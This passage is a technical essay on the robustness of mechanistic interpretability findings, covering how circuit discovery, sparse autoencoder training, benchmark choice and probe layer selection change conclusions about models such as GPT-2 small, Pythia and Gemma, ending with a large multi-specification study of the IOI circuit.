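The Jaccard index between the 10-connection and 28-connection circuits is 0.086. It is low partly because the circuits differ in size, and would be only 0.36 even if the 28-connection circuit contained the whole 10-connection circuit. But the two share only three connections, and the 28-connection circuit contains the whole 16-connection circuit, so the 10-connection and 16-connection circuits can share at most three. Their index is therefore at most 3/23, or 0.13, although both have an error of 0.20.

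An analyst can't use the error score to choose between these two settings, though it is sometimes fair to exclude specifications that perform badly. Yet the two circuits would lead to very different accounts of how the model compares years.

Five of the seven settings had the same error of 0.20, with circuits of 10 to 23 connections. On IOI, the same five settings all had an error of 0.69, and one of their circuits had only three connections. These circuits may be equally good, or they may all do little, with the score mostly reflecting the activations patched in for everything else. Scoring an empty circuit, with every connection patched, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

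In a larger exercise, Méloux and colleagues varied several parts of the procedure at once for GPT-2 small on the greater-than task and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, and only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The most common connection, from a late MLP to the output, appeared in 92%. The circuits seem to share a small stable centre with a changing periphery, but the exercise varied the data sample along with the method, so we can't tell from the counts alone how much of the periphery is noise.

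### Counterfactuals that change the question

Changing the counterfactual input can change the estimand. Méloux and colleagues tested this by making corrupted inputs from random noise. They added noise to GPT-2 small's word embeddings at nine amplitudes between 0.01 and 5. The Jaccard index varied most, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2. (This means that the overlap was least consistent there, which isn't the same as lowest.)

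They interpret the noise amplitude as part of the question, because it determines whether the experiment identifies components that respond to a small disturbance or a large one. There is good reason to expect the answers to differ. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six IOI heads from their clean values to their counterfactual ones, the interaction between each head and the rest of the model grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The nine amplitudes are thus closer to nine related estimands than to nine ways of estimating one. Plotting the result against the amplitude, as Méloux and colleagues recommend, is more informative than pooling results across amplitudes.

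Ordinary text can also make a bad counterfactual. *CircuitSteer* (2026) searched Gemma-2-2B for circuits behind particular behaviours by contrasting prompts that show the behaviour with prompts that don't. It kept the first set fixed and replaced the second. For toxic text, switching to unrelated web pages reduced the overlap in the circuits' connections to 0.07. Yet the steering vectors, directions added to activations to change the behaviour, stayed fairly similar and had similar effects.

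For sycophancy, the same switch made the method fail completely. The sycophancy prompts were multiple-choice questions and the web pages weren't, so the comparison could no longer separate sycophancy from the multiple-choice format. Web text is therefore an invalid option for sycophancy, though it might be defensible for toxicity. Whether it belongs in the space of reasonable choices depends on the behaviour under study, so a standard list of acceptable counterfactuals could not determine this in advance.

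### Templates that may be different tasks

Paraphrases are harder to classify because people consider the task unchanged. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement sentences from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also depended on the template for the IOI and greater-than tasks, and in a Pythia model.

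This is consistent with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrase. They compared circuits averaged over whole data sets, and they didn't paraphrase the agreement task. An average over many templates can be stable even if the model doesn't use the resulting circuit on any single template.

Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task with endless possible phrasings. They propose defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This definition would be useful for steering a model, but it would make a robustness check circular, because the circuit would be robust across the task by definition.

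Evidence from other levels of detail is mixed. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that two styles of prompting shared an average of 73% of the attention heads that represent the task. But a shared head may not work the same way in both cases. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compared IOI sentences that open with "Mary and John" to ones that open with "John and Mary". John is the giver in both. One of the name movers in GPT-2 small appeared in both circuits and played the same role, but received completely different signals.

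Whether to vary the templates depends on how broad the claim is. Writing about "the IOI circuit" suggests that the result applies to any sentence of that kind, so the space should include reasonable rewordings. If an author claims to explain only one template, the space can leave out the others, provided the title and abstract make the same limited claim.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

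Circuits with different connections may still perform the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task that doesn't depend on meaning. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. It should continue with the target. The counterfactual input replaces the repeated words with other random ones.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data. In four conditions, every word in a prompt came from a single band. The fifth condition, a control, mixed the bands in proportion to word frequency. The researchers used only lowercase words and matched the bands for word length, so that frequency would be the main difference. They found the circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that removes a connection whenever doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold. They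 ran it on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with three independent samples per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

| Model | Mean Jaccard index, same band | Mean Jaccard index, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In the largest model, only about 27% of a circuit's connections appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different word-frequency bands fall 0.634 short of perfect overlap, and circuits from the same band fall 0.615 short, so word frequency explains about 3% of the mismatch. The difference between these two kinds of comparison is statistically significant in every model, but it is tiny compared with the noise. Someone who compared just one circuit for rare words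 with one for common words would probably conclude that the model handles them differently.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then compared what the circuits do. They started with the strict core, the connections common to all five conditions, and added connections they had classified as specific to one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band itself.

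In every model, though, the gain on the band itself equals the gap between the strict core and the full circuit. This suggests that the test added everything outside the strict core, including connections that several bands share. If so, good transfer would be less surprising. A second result doesn't have this problem. The strict core alone recovered only 14% to 71% of the full circuit's accuracy, but the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Adding connections unique to one band made almost no difference.

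Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the model's internal state between prompts from different bands. At the best layer, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. Whether the two prompts came from the same band made little difference.

The same results would appear if the procedure could not detect differences, so they tested it on small transformers trained on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should answer from a memorised table. The procedure found the difference in the six models where separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement again found different connections and good transfer.

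This is strong evidence that the bands don't rely on separate mechanisms, at least for copying in Pythia models, but the circuits aren't interchangeable in every use. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, while circuits found on common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues are probably right to attribute this gap to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the others' connections.

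### Which connections the test leaves intact

These comparisons depend on an easily overlooked detail of the test. Suppose the discovery algorithm keeps the connection from head A to head B but removes the one from A to C.

- *Edge-level evaluation* gives B the clean signal from A and gives C the corrupted one. It tests exactly the connections that the algorithm selected.
- *Source-level evaluation* gives both B and C the clean signal, because A is the source of at least one selected connection. It tests a larger circuit than the algorithm found.

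The strict core of Pythia-1.4B had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. The gap in Pythia-70M was 22 points. Source-level evaluation thus makes a badly incomplete set of connections look like a nearly complete explanation. It also hides differences between circuits, because circuits with different connections from the same heads become identical.

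As with the IOI circuit, a claim about connections needs the edge-level test. Source-level evaluation is reasonable for the coarser claim that a certain set of heads and MLP blocks is enough for the task.

### The outcome measure needs a reason too

Two specifications can disagree on one measure and agree on another. For example, two Pythia-1.4B circuits from different bands disagree about most of the mechanism when compared by their connections, but largely agree when compared by transfer. The choice of what to record for each specification can therefore determine the conclusion of a multiverse analysis before any specification runs.

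"Function" isn't a single measure either. For models above 70 million parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits agreed in 78% to 93% of cases on whether the model would get a prompt right. Much of this agreement could be due to chance. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example, an observed agreement of 85% would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Circuits can score far lower on kappa than on transfer, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.0146 for circuits found under different specifications.

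Transfer can also work in only one direction, which a symmetric measure like the Jaccard index can't show. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin et al., 2026) studied models that complete repeated segments in proteins. The circuit for approximate repeats also handled exact ones, but the circuits for exact repeats didn't fully recover performance on approximate ones.

| Claim | Suitable comparison |
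|---|---|
| These particular connections carry out the task | Overlap in connections, judged against the overlap between repeated samples under one specification |
| Each circuit is enough for the task | Edge-level accuracy of every circuit on every set of prompts |
| The circuits succeed and fail on the same prompts | Agreement prompt by prompt, corrected for chance |
| The circuits perform the same computation | Swapping internal states between prompts, and comparing the signals that shared heads receive |

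As with sorting options into types, the analyst should choose how to compare circuits before seeing the results, because the same circuits can look stable when compared by transfer but fragile when compared by the Jaccard index.

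## Components, neurons, dictionaries and layers as units of analysis

The circuits for common and rare words had different connections but did much the same job, so whether they matched depended on the level of the comparison. A similar problem arises earlier, when the analyst decides whether the parts of a circuit are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, single neurons, or features from a dictionary. Li and Subramani ran one study both with heads and MLP blocks and with neurons, and got opposite answers to two questions: whether the model uses the same parts for every example of a task, and whether those parts are specific to that task.

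### One study at two levels

The study covered five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were IOI, two-digit addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about colours named in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. Li and Subramani scored every unit on 1,000 examples per task and, for each example, kept the top 10% of units as its circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

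They did all this twice, once with EAP-IG and once with relevance patching (RelP). Like EAP-IG, RelP estimates the effect of a patch from slopes, but it changes the rules for computing them, for instance by treating attention patterns as fixed.

In the table, *reuse* is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The *specificity gap* is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit, minus the average accuracy it loses without another task's circuit.

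| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

When circuits are made of coarse units, the model uses the same units for nearly every example, but removing another task's circuit does about as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their tasks, but few neurons recur from one example to the next.

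Both results are valid. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons. If one block helps with every addition problem but relies on a different hundred neurons each time, the block appears in every example's circuit, while hardly any neuron appears in many of them. Removing the block also disables thousands of neurons that addition doesn't need but other tasks might. "The model reuses its parts" can therefore be true of blocks and false of neurons. This makes the level of description a type N choice, and an average of 88.6% and 3.9% would describe neither level.

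The contrast has exceptions. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI did not change accuracy on IOI. The components in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit were fairly specific to addition. Removing them reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

The 10% cutoff also affects the coarse result. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so an example's circuit can contain at most 24. EAP-IG ranked MLP blocks so highly that they made up more than 90% of the circuits in both Gemma models, and Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks. If two circuits each consist of 24 of those blocks, they must share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least 22/26, or about 0.85, whatever the tasks are. A multiverse at this level should therefore vary the cutoff.

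### When the scoring method matters more than the task

The component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task averaged 0.23. In these results, changing the scoring method altered a circuit more than changing the task did.

The Gemma models probably account for much of this. Their EAP-IG circuits consisted mostly of MLP blocks, while their RelP circuits included many more attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average circuit sizes imply an overlap between tasks of about 0.3 to 0.4. The overlap between methods ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 across the two Llama models, so circuits there differed about as much between methods as between tasks.

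The two methods' scores for the same components had an average rank correlation of only 0.36, so the methods are not interchangeable. They also estimate slightly different things. RelP, as Li and Subramani ran it, approximates restoring a corrupted run, whereas EAP-IG averages over the path between the two inputs. For now, the scoring method is type U. The models have between 234 and 1,188 components, few enough to patch each one exactly on a sample of prompts and see which method's scores are closer to the exact results.

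In Gemma 2 2B, the main advantage of dictionary features over neurons was smaller circuits, which averaged 226 features instead of 2,242 neurons. Features did not combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of that difference came from addition. The specificity gaps were nearly equal, at 28% and 30% of normal accuracy.

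### How a sparse autoencoder is made

Features also come with choices that neurons don't, because somebody has to train the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder learns one as follows:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record each activation, *x*, at one place in the model.
2. An *encoder* turns *x* into a longer list of numbers, *f*, one for each feature. Most of them should be zero.
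3. A *decoder* rebuilds the activation. Each feature has a direction, and the decoder adds up the directions, weighted by *f*, to get an approximation *x̂*.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λS*(*f*). The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows when more features are active, and *λ* sets its strength.

The analyst has to choose at least five things:

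- **Random seed:** the starting weights.
- **Width:** the number of features.
- **Sparsity:** how many features are active at once.
- **Architecture:** how the autoencoder keeps features inactive. ReLU autoencoders penalise the total activity, TopK keeps only the *k* largest values, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka autoencoders nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, so that the first features have to work on their own.
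- **Training data:** which text, and how much.

Researchers make these choices differently. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and concluded that differences in design, aims and settings make it hard to say how well sparse autoencoders work.

### Changing only the random seed

The seed ought to be the most harmless of the five choices. To test this, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same text in the same order and changed nothing but the starting weights. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with its best counterpart in another. A feature counted as shared if the pair had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the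 same and 0 when they are at right angles.)

Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features, and wider dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of a typical dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of the unshared features had good explanations, so a researcher who trains one dictionary will probably miss features worth knowing about.

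Longer training increased the overlap, while widening the dictionary or letting more features be active reduced it. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens of training. More training text therefore apparently won't remove all of the instability, unlike sampling noise in a circuit, which more prompts will eventually remove.

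They also compared architectures on the same layer, with 16,384 features in each dictionary:

| Architecture | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

ReLU is by far the most stable but reconstructs the activations least accurately, so choosing a dictionary for its stability alone would give a worse description of the model.

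In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion and ranked the architectures the other way round. Their TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.80 between paired features, higher than that of their ReLU dictionaries. Part of the disagreement may come from the measure. If half the pairs have a similarity of 1.0 and half 0.6, the average is 0.80, but only half the features pass the 0.7 threshold. Song and colleagues had also tuned each architecture for consistency before comparing them, and their ReLU dictionaries contained many rarely active features, which match poorly. This evidence doesn't justify excluding either architecture as unstable.

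Much of the instability may be less serious than it sounds, because different sets of features can describe the same space, just as different pairs of axes can describe every point on a sheet of paper. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features rarely recurred individually but together covered much the same region of activation space in every run. To see whether this could explain the instability, they built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost every time. Features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the plane itself was recoverable. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

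The seed is a clear type E choice, since nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. Each specification should include several seeds, just as it would include bootstrap samples, to measure how often a feature recurs. If a paper's main feature appears in two runs out of ten, the results may still support a claim about the region the feature lies in, but not about the feature itself.

Researchers who use ready-made dictionaries can hold the seed fixed without knowing it. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every dictionary in Gemma Scope, its large public collection. Comparing widths or layers within that collection therefore keeps the seed constant, which may make the dictionaries look more alike than they would with different seeds.

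### Is there a right width?

If one dictionary contained the model's true parts, its width would be the only correct choice. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

One way to test a dictionary's completeness is to insert features from a larger dictionary and check whether the reconstruction improves. In a test on GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, so it was missing information.

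The sparsity penalty causes a different problem in larger dictionaries. Suppose the inputs are coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a separate feature for each combination and activate only "blue square". Training favours the second description because it is sparser, even though "blue square" isn't atomic.

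Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. With about four parts per feature, it accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions. This is good evidence that many features are partly compounds, though the remaining 45% may be content that the smaller parts don't capture.

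They advise researchers to try several widths and use the one that suits the task. Width is therefore type N if the claim requires features of a certain grain. For example, a study of how a model represents colour needs a "blue" feature, so a dictionary with only "blue square" and "blue circle" suits it poorly. If the claim doesn't specify how fine the features should be, width is type U, and researchers should run a separate analysis for each width.

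### Choosing a dictionary by its benchmark score

Analysts could shorten the list of dictionaries by keeping only the best. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) seems to make this possible, since it tests more than 200 autoencoders of seven architectures on eight measures. Some measures assess how well a dictionary preserves the model's predictions. Others test whether a single feature is enough to detect a concept, or whether removing a few features removes one concept without affecting related ones.

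The ranking of dictionary types depended on the measure. At common levels of sparsity, Matryoshka dictionaries came first on five of the eight measures, but they were worse than TopK at reconstruction. ReLU dictionaries came last on reconstruction, but those with more than 200 active features were the best at detecting a concept from one feature. Widening a dictionary usually improved reconstruction and made the features easier to explain, but it worsened *absorption*, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. For example, a feature for words starting with S might miss a few such words because more specific features activate instead. Karvonen and colleagues found no level of sparsity that was best for everything, and they argue against merging the measures into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

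The measures are also less reliable than they look. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six evaluations from the suite. Rankings by different measures had an average correlation of 0.44 when the dictionaries were very different, but only 0.08 among four variants of the Matryoshka design. Chanin trained each variant from three seeds, and on several measures a different variant ranked first for each seed.

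Two measures did especially badly. One is how well removing features corrects a biased classifier, and the other is how selectively removing features damages a classifier for one class. In some settings, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends abandoning both measures. Matryoshka had come first on five measures, including these two, so dropping them leaves three.

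A benchmark can justify excluding a dictionary that is clearly worse on something the claim requires. But when two dictionaries have similar scores, the benchmark can't establish which is better, and the similarity isn't evidence that they are equivalent. They could still make different errors, as did the language models that detected personality traits in politicians' speeches. Dictionaries with similar scores are type U unless someone has compared them on the kind of result the study is about.

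Sometimes the best option is not to use a dictionary. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried digit in a sum. Dictionary features did no better than plain neurons, and a supervised method, which learns from labelled examples, did best. For a claim about one known concept, a multiverse with 20 dictionaries and no supervised method would leave out the strongest option.

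### Three reasons for picking a layer

Every dictionary belongs to a particular layer, and so does every *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's activations. Researchers often choose the layer by precedent. Leask and colleagues, for example, used layer 8 of GPT-2 small because an earlier study had used it. Whether this is fine depends on the claim.

Layers can be interchangeable. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds was almost constant across the middle layers but lower in the earlier layers and the last one. A study of seed overlap could therefore treat the middle layers as type E and run all of them.

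In other studies, the layer is part of the claim. One tests the claim that a model recalls facts in its middle layers by comparing layers, and pooling them would hide any difference.

The third case is a claim that a representation exists at some unspecified place in the model. The analyst then has to search for it, and searching inflates the score. Suppose a probe is useless at all 26 layers and the test has 100 true-or-false statements. Its accuracy at each layer has a standard deviation of 5 points around 50%. If the errors were independent, the best of the 26 layers would score around 60% by luck. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real inflation would be smaller, but not zero. The analyst can avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of statements and reporting the score on another. Mueller and colleagues provide separate data for training, tuning and testing in their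 benchmark, and they keep one of the test sets private. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data.

Held-out data of the same kind may still not be enough to choose a layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares probes trained at every layer to separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, so a researcher who looked only at these scores could reasonably have picked layer 5 or layer 15.

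In layers 4 to 10, the same probes labeled almost all true negated statements false and almost all false ones true. By the middle layers, they worked on negated statements too.

A plausible explanation is that early layers represent whether the things in a statement are associated with each other. "Paris" and "France" are associated, which makes "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is not in France" false. In affirmative statements, association and truth coincide, so adding more affirmative examples can't show which of the two the probe has found. To choose the layer properly, an analyst needs statements for which association and truth differ, such as negated ones.

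### Sorting the choices for one claim

The negation results are one reason to doubt the claim that a model represents the truth of a statement in a single direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which covers 14 models, gives another. It found that reading truth off a single axis worked less well than using a full linear probe, and that the gap widened with the share of facts the model couldn't produce itself. It also cites earlier work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who found that truth occupies two dimensions, one of which tracks whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

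An analyst might sort the choices like this. The last four rows apply only if the analyst looks for the direction among a dictionary's features.

| Choice | Type | Reason and treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation, one neuron or one feature | N | The claim is about a direction, which can be spread over many neurons or features. Use the whole activation, and analyse the others separately. |
| Affirmative statements only, or negated ones too | N | Affirmative statements can't distinguish truth from things that go together. Include both. |
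| Facts the model knows, or all facts | N | A model may lack a truth direction for a fact because it doesn't know the fact. Analyse the two sets separately. |
| Early or middle layers | N | Early layers can fail on negation. Choose on held-out statements of both kinds. |
| Layers next to the chosen one | E | Run them all, provided they do about equally well on the held-out statements. |
| Method of fitting the direction | U | Methods may respond differently to properties that accompany truth. Analyse each separately. |
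| Random split into training and test statements | E | Repeat the split and report an interval. |
| Dictionary seed | E | Train several and report how often the feature reappears. |
| Dictionary width and sparsity | U | A wide dictionary may divide truth into "true geography" and "true arithmetic". Analyse each setting separately. |
| Dictionary architecture | U | The evidence on stability and quality conflicts. Analyse each separately. |
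| Dictionary training data | U, or N if the text has few false statements | A dictionary can't learn a contrast it rarely meets. Check the text first. |

Some of these labels depend on what "represents" means. A probe shows that truth can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. To claim that the model relies on the direction, the analyst also has to change the activation along it and see whether the model's answers change. For that claim, probing and intervening are type N, even if their results agree closely.

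The label for neighbouring layers is also provisional, because it depends on the claim. Probes at layers 14 and 15 could both score 95% while pointing in quite different directions. The layers would still be interchangeable for the claim that each has some single direction that carries truth. But if the author publishes one direction for others to use throughout the model, the layers would no longer be interchangeable, and the claim has to name the layer.

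## A 15,840-specification study of one language task

Sorting options by what they measure takes judgement, and two careful analysts could label the choices in a truth-direction study differently. A simpler rule is to admit any option that someone has already published. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Ajay Pravin Mahale, Hochschule Trier, August 2026) applied this rule to the IOI task and ran 15,840 specifications of circuit discovery on GPT-2 small.

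The European Union's AI Act motivated the study. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that covers, among other things, the system's "general logic", and a provider could use a circuit to supply part of this. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who used the same software on the same system, but chose different defensible settings, would file compatible statements. An earlier paper, *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026), dealt with how to word such statements and describes a pipeline that turns the attention heads found by patching into written explanations.

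### Seven choices, all with a precedent

| Choice | What it settles | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery objective | the quantity whose slope gives each connection its score | 7 |
| Ablation | the value that replaces an activation | 7 |
| Counterfactual prompts | the prompts that supply the replacement | 4 |
| Metric | how to score a circuit | 4 |
| Threshold | how well a circuit must score | 3 |
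| Prompt variant | the form of the IOI sentences | 2 |
| Seed | which sentences to sample | 5 |

Two of the seven ablations don't use counterfactual prompts, so ablations and prompts combine in 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 ways instead of 28. That makes 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 discovery runs, each ranking the model's 32,491 connections by importance. The metric and the threshold then determine how many of the top connections to keep, from 10 to 10,000. With four metrics and three thresholds, the plan had 18,480 specifications.

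Most of the options come from AutoCircuit, the software library that Miller and colleagues released with their study of faithfulness scores. Its documentation lists seven ablations: zero, resampling and five kinds of average. The averages differ in which prompts they cover and whether each word position gets its own average. The worked example on the *Circuit Discovery* page uses the same task and model, and divides the model into connections in the same way. The four sets of counterfactual prompts come from Wang and colleagues.

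Mahale took every option from elsewhere, so couldn't invent strange ones to make circuits look unstable. Mahale also preregistered the study, fixing the decision thresholds on 6 August, committing the plan before the main run and drafting an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes. The paper is dated 12 August, so one person can now do an analysis of this size in about a week.

### From a circuit to a statement

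To compare filings instead of circuits, Mahale wrote code that uses a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement. A language model could have written more natural statements, but it might have described the same circuit differently on different runs.

The rule produces one statement for the person who oversees the system and another for a person affected by its decisions. The overseer's statement first gives whether most of the circuit lies in the early, middle or late layers, then the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed), and then the parts of the input that matter most. The affected person's statement starts with the input. Both come in three levels of detail. The headline results use the overseer's statement at the middle level, which gives only the layers and the size. Nine statements are possible at this level, for example "a distributed circuit, mainly in the early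 layers".

These statements leave out what the circuit does. Two analysts could agree on everything Wang and colleagues found about what the different heads do and still produce different statements under Mahale's rule. The study therefore measures the stability of claims about a circuit's location and size, which seem to describe little of a system's general logic.

One of the seven discovery objectives crashed on all 220 of its runs, leaving 1,320 runs and 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these specifications, no circuit met the threshold, so they produced no statement. These cases were spread very unevenly across the metrics. The results describe the remaining 7,561 specifications.

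### Measuring disagreement

*Explanation Multiplicity* summarises the statements with two numbers. Let *N* be the number of specifications and *n*₍c₎ the number that yield statement *c*. Then:

- **Flip rate** = 1 − Σ *n*₍c₎(*n*₍c₎ − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)], the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, yield different statements.
- **Modal share** = the largest *n*₍c₎ / *N*, the share of specifications that yield the most common statement.

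Suppose ten specifications yield "early" five times, "late" three times and "middle" twice. Of the 90 ordered pairs of specifications, 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 agree, so the flip rate is 62/90, or 69%. The modal share is 50%. The highest possible flip rate depends on the number of possible statements. With nine statements and many specifications, it is about 89%.

The actual flip rate was 73.2%, and the modal share was 41.1%. The 95% interval for the flip rate, 72.5% to 73.8%, reflects uncertainty only within this grid of options, not across other models, tasks or methods.

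| Statement | Share of specifications |
|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 41.1% |
| Late layers, sparse | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate | 8.7% |
| Late layers, distributed | 6.5% |
| Early layers, sparse | 6.3% |
| The other four | 9.0% |

The boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed have little effect on the flip rate, which stays between 72% and 75% when all of them are halved or doubled. Less detailed statements flipped less often, but disagreement was still common. When the statement named only the layers, the flip rate was 57.3%. The vaguest statement for an affected person has only two possible versions, and 39.5% of pairs still disagreed.

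### Do "early" and "late" contradict each other?

Mahale says that the two most common statements contradict each other because they attribute the same behaviour to opposite ends of the model, which would be a serious problem for anyone relying on the filing. But the layers named are closely correlated with circuit size. About 74% of the sparse circuits are mainly in the late layers, and about 84% of the distributed ones are mainly in the early layers.

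This would happen if the few strongest connections were close to the output and most of the weaker ones came earlier. The same ranking would then give a "late" circuit to an analyst who kept ten connections and an "early" one to an analyst who kept 10,000, and both could be right about the connections they kept. But size can't be the whole explanation, because 27% of pairs still disagree when the two circuits are the same size and the statement names only the layers.

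Differences in size also limit the Jaccard index between circuits. A circuit of 10 connections and one of 10,000 can't have an index above 0.001, even if the larger contains the smaller. The median index between two circuits was 0.04, which *Explanation Multiplicity* describes as near-disjoint. But the published number of circuits of each size implies that the median would be only 0.05 even if every larger circuit contained every smaller one. A median of 0.04 is therefore weak evidence that the analysts found different connections.

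The rest of the distribution is better evidence of disagreement. About a fifth of the pairs consist of two circuits of equal size and so could have matched perfectly, but only 1% of all pairs had an index above 0.8. The average was 0.14, about 45 times what random circuits of the median size (200 connections) would give. The discovery methods clearly detect something about the model, but they often identify different connections as important.

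### Do the circuits answer alike?

Bayat Makou and colleagues had found circuits with different connections that did the same job, and Mahale calls this the strongest objection to the study. If all 7,561 circuits were versions of one mechanism, a high flip rate would show only that the statements describe it in different ways.

To test this, Mahale recorded whether each circuit got each prompt right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts on average, but chance alone would produce about 59.7% agreement, given how often the circuits were right. Cohen's kappa was therefore only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

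The circuits certainly aren't interchangeable as tools, but a kappa near zero doesn't show that they use different mechanisms. The smallest circuits were only 51% accurate, while the full model prefers the right name 99% of the time, so these circuits have more or less failed at the task. Their answers would hardly correlate with anything, including the answers of larger circuits that contain them. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time, so their kappa depends almost entirely on whether they share their few mistakes.

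Bayat Makou and colleagues relied mainly on two tests that Mahale didn't use, transfer between conditions and swapped internal states. They also kept the discovery method fixed and varied only the words in the prompts, whereas Mahale varied the method. One method may well find equivalent circuits on different words even if different methods find circuits that aren't equivalent.

### Standardising one choice at a time

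A regulator might try to reduce the disagreement by prescribing part of the method. To estimate the effect, Mahale recalculated the flip rate using only pairs of specifications that made the same choice on one axis.

| Choice standardised | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
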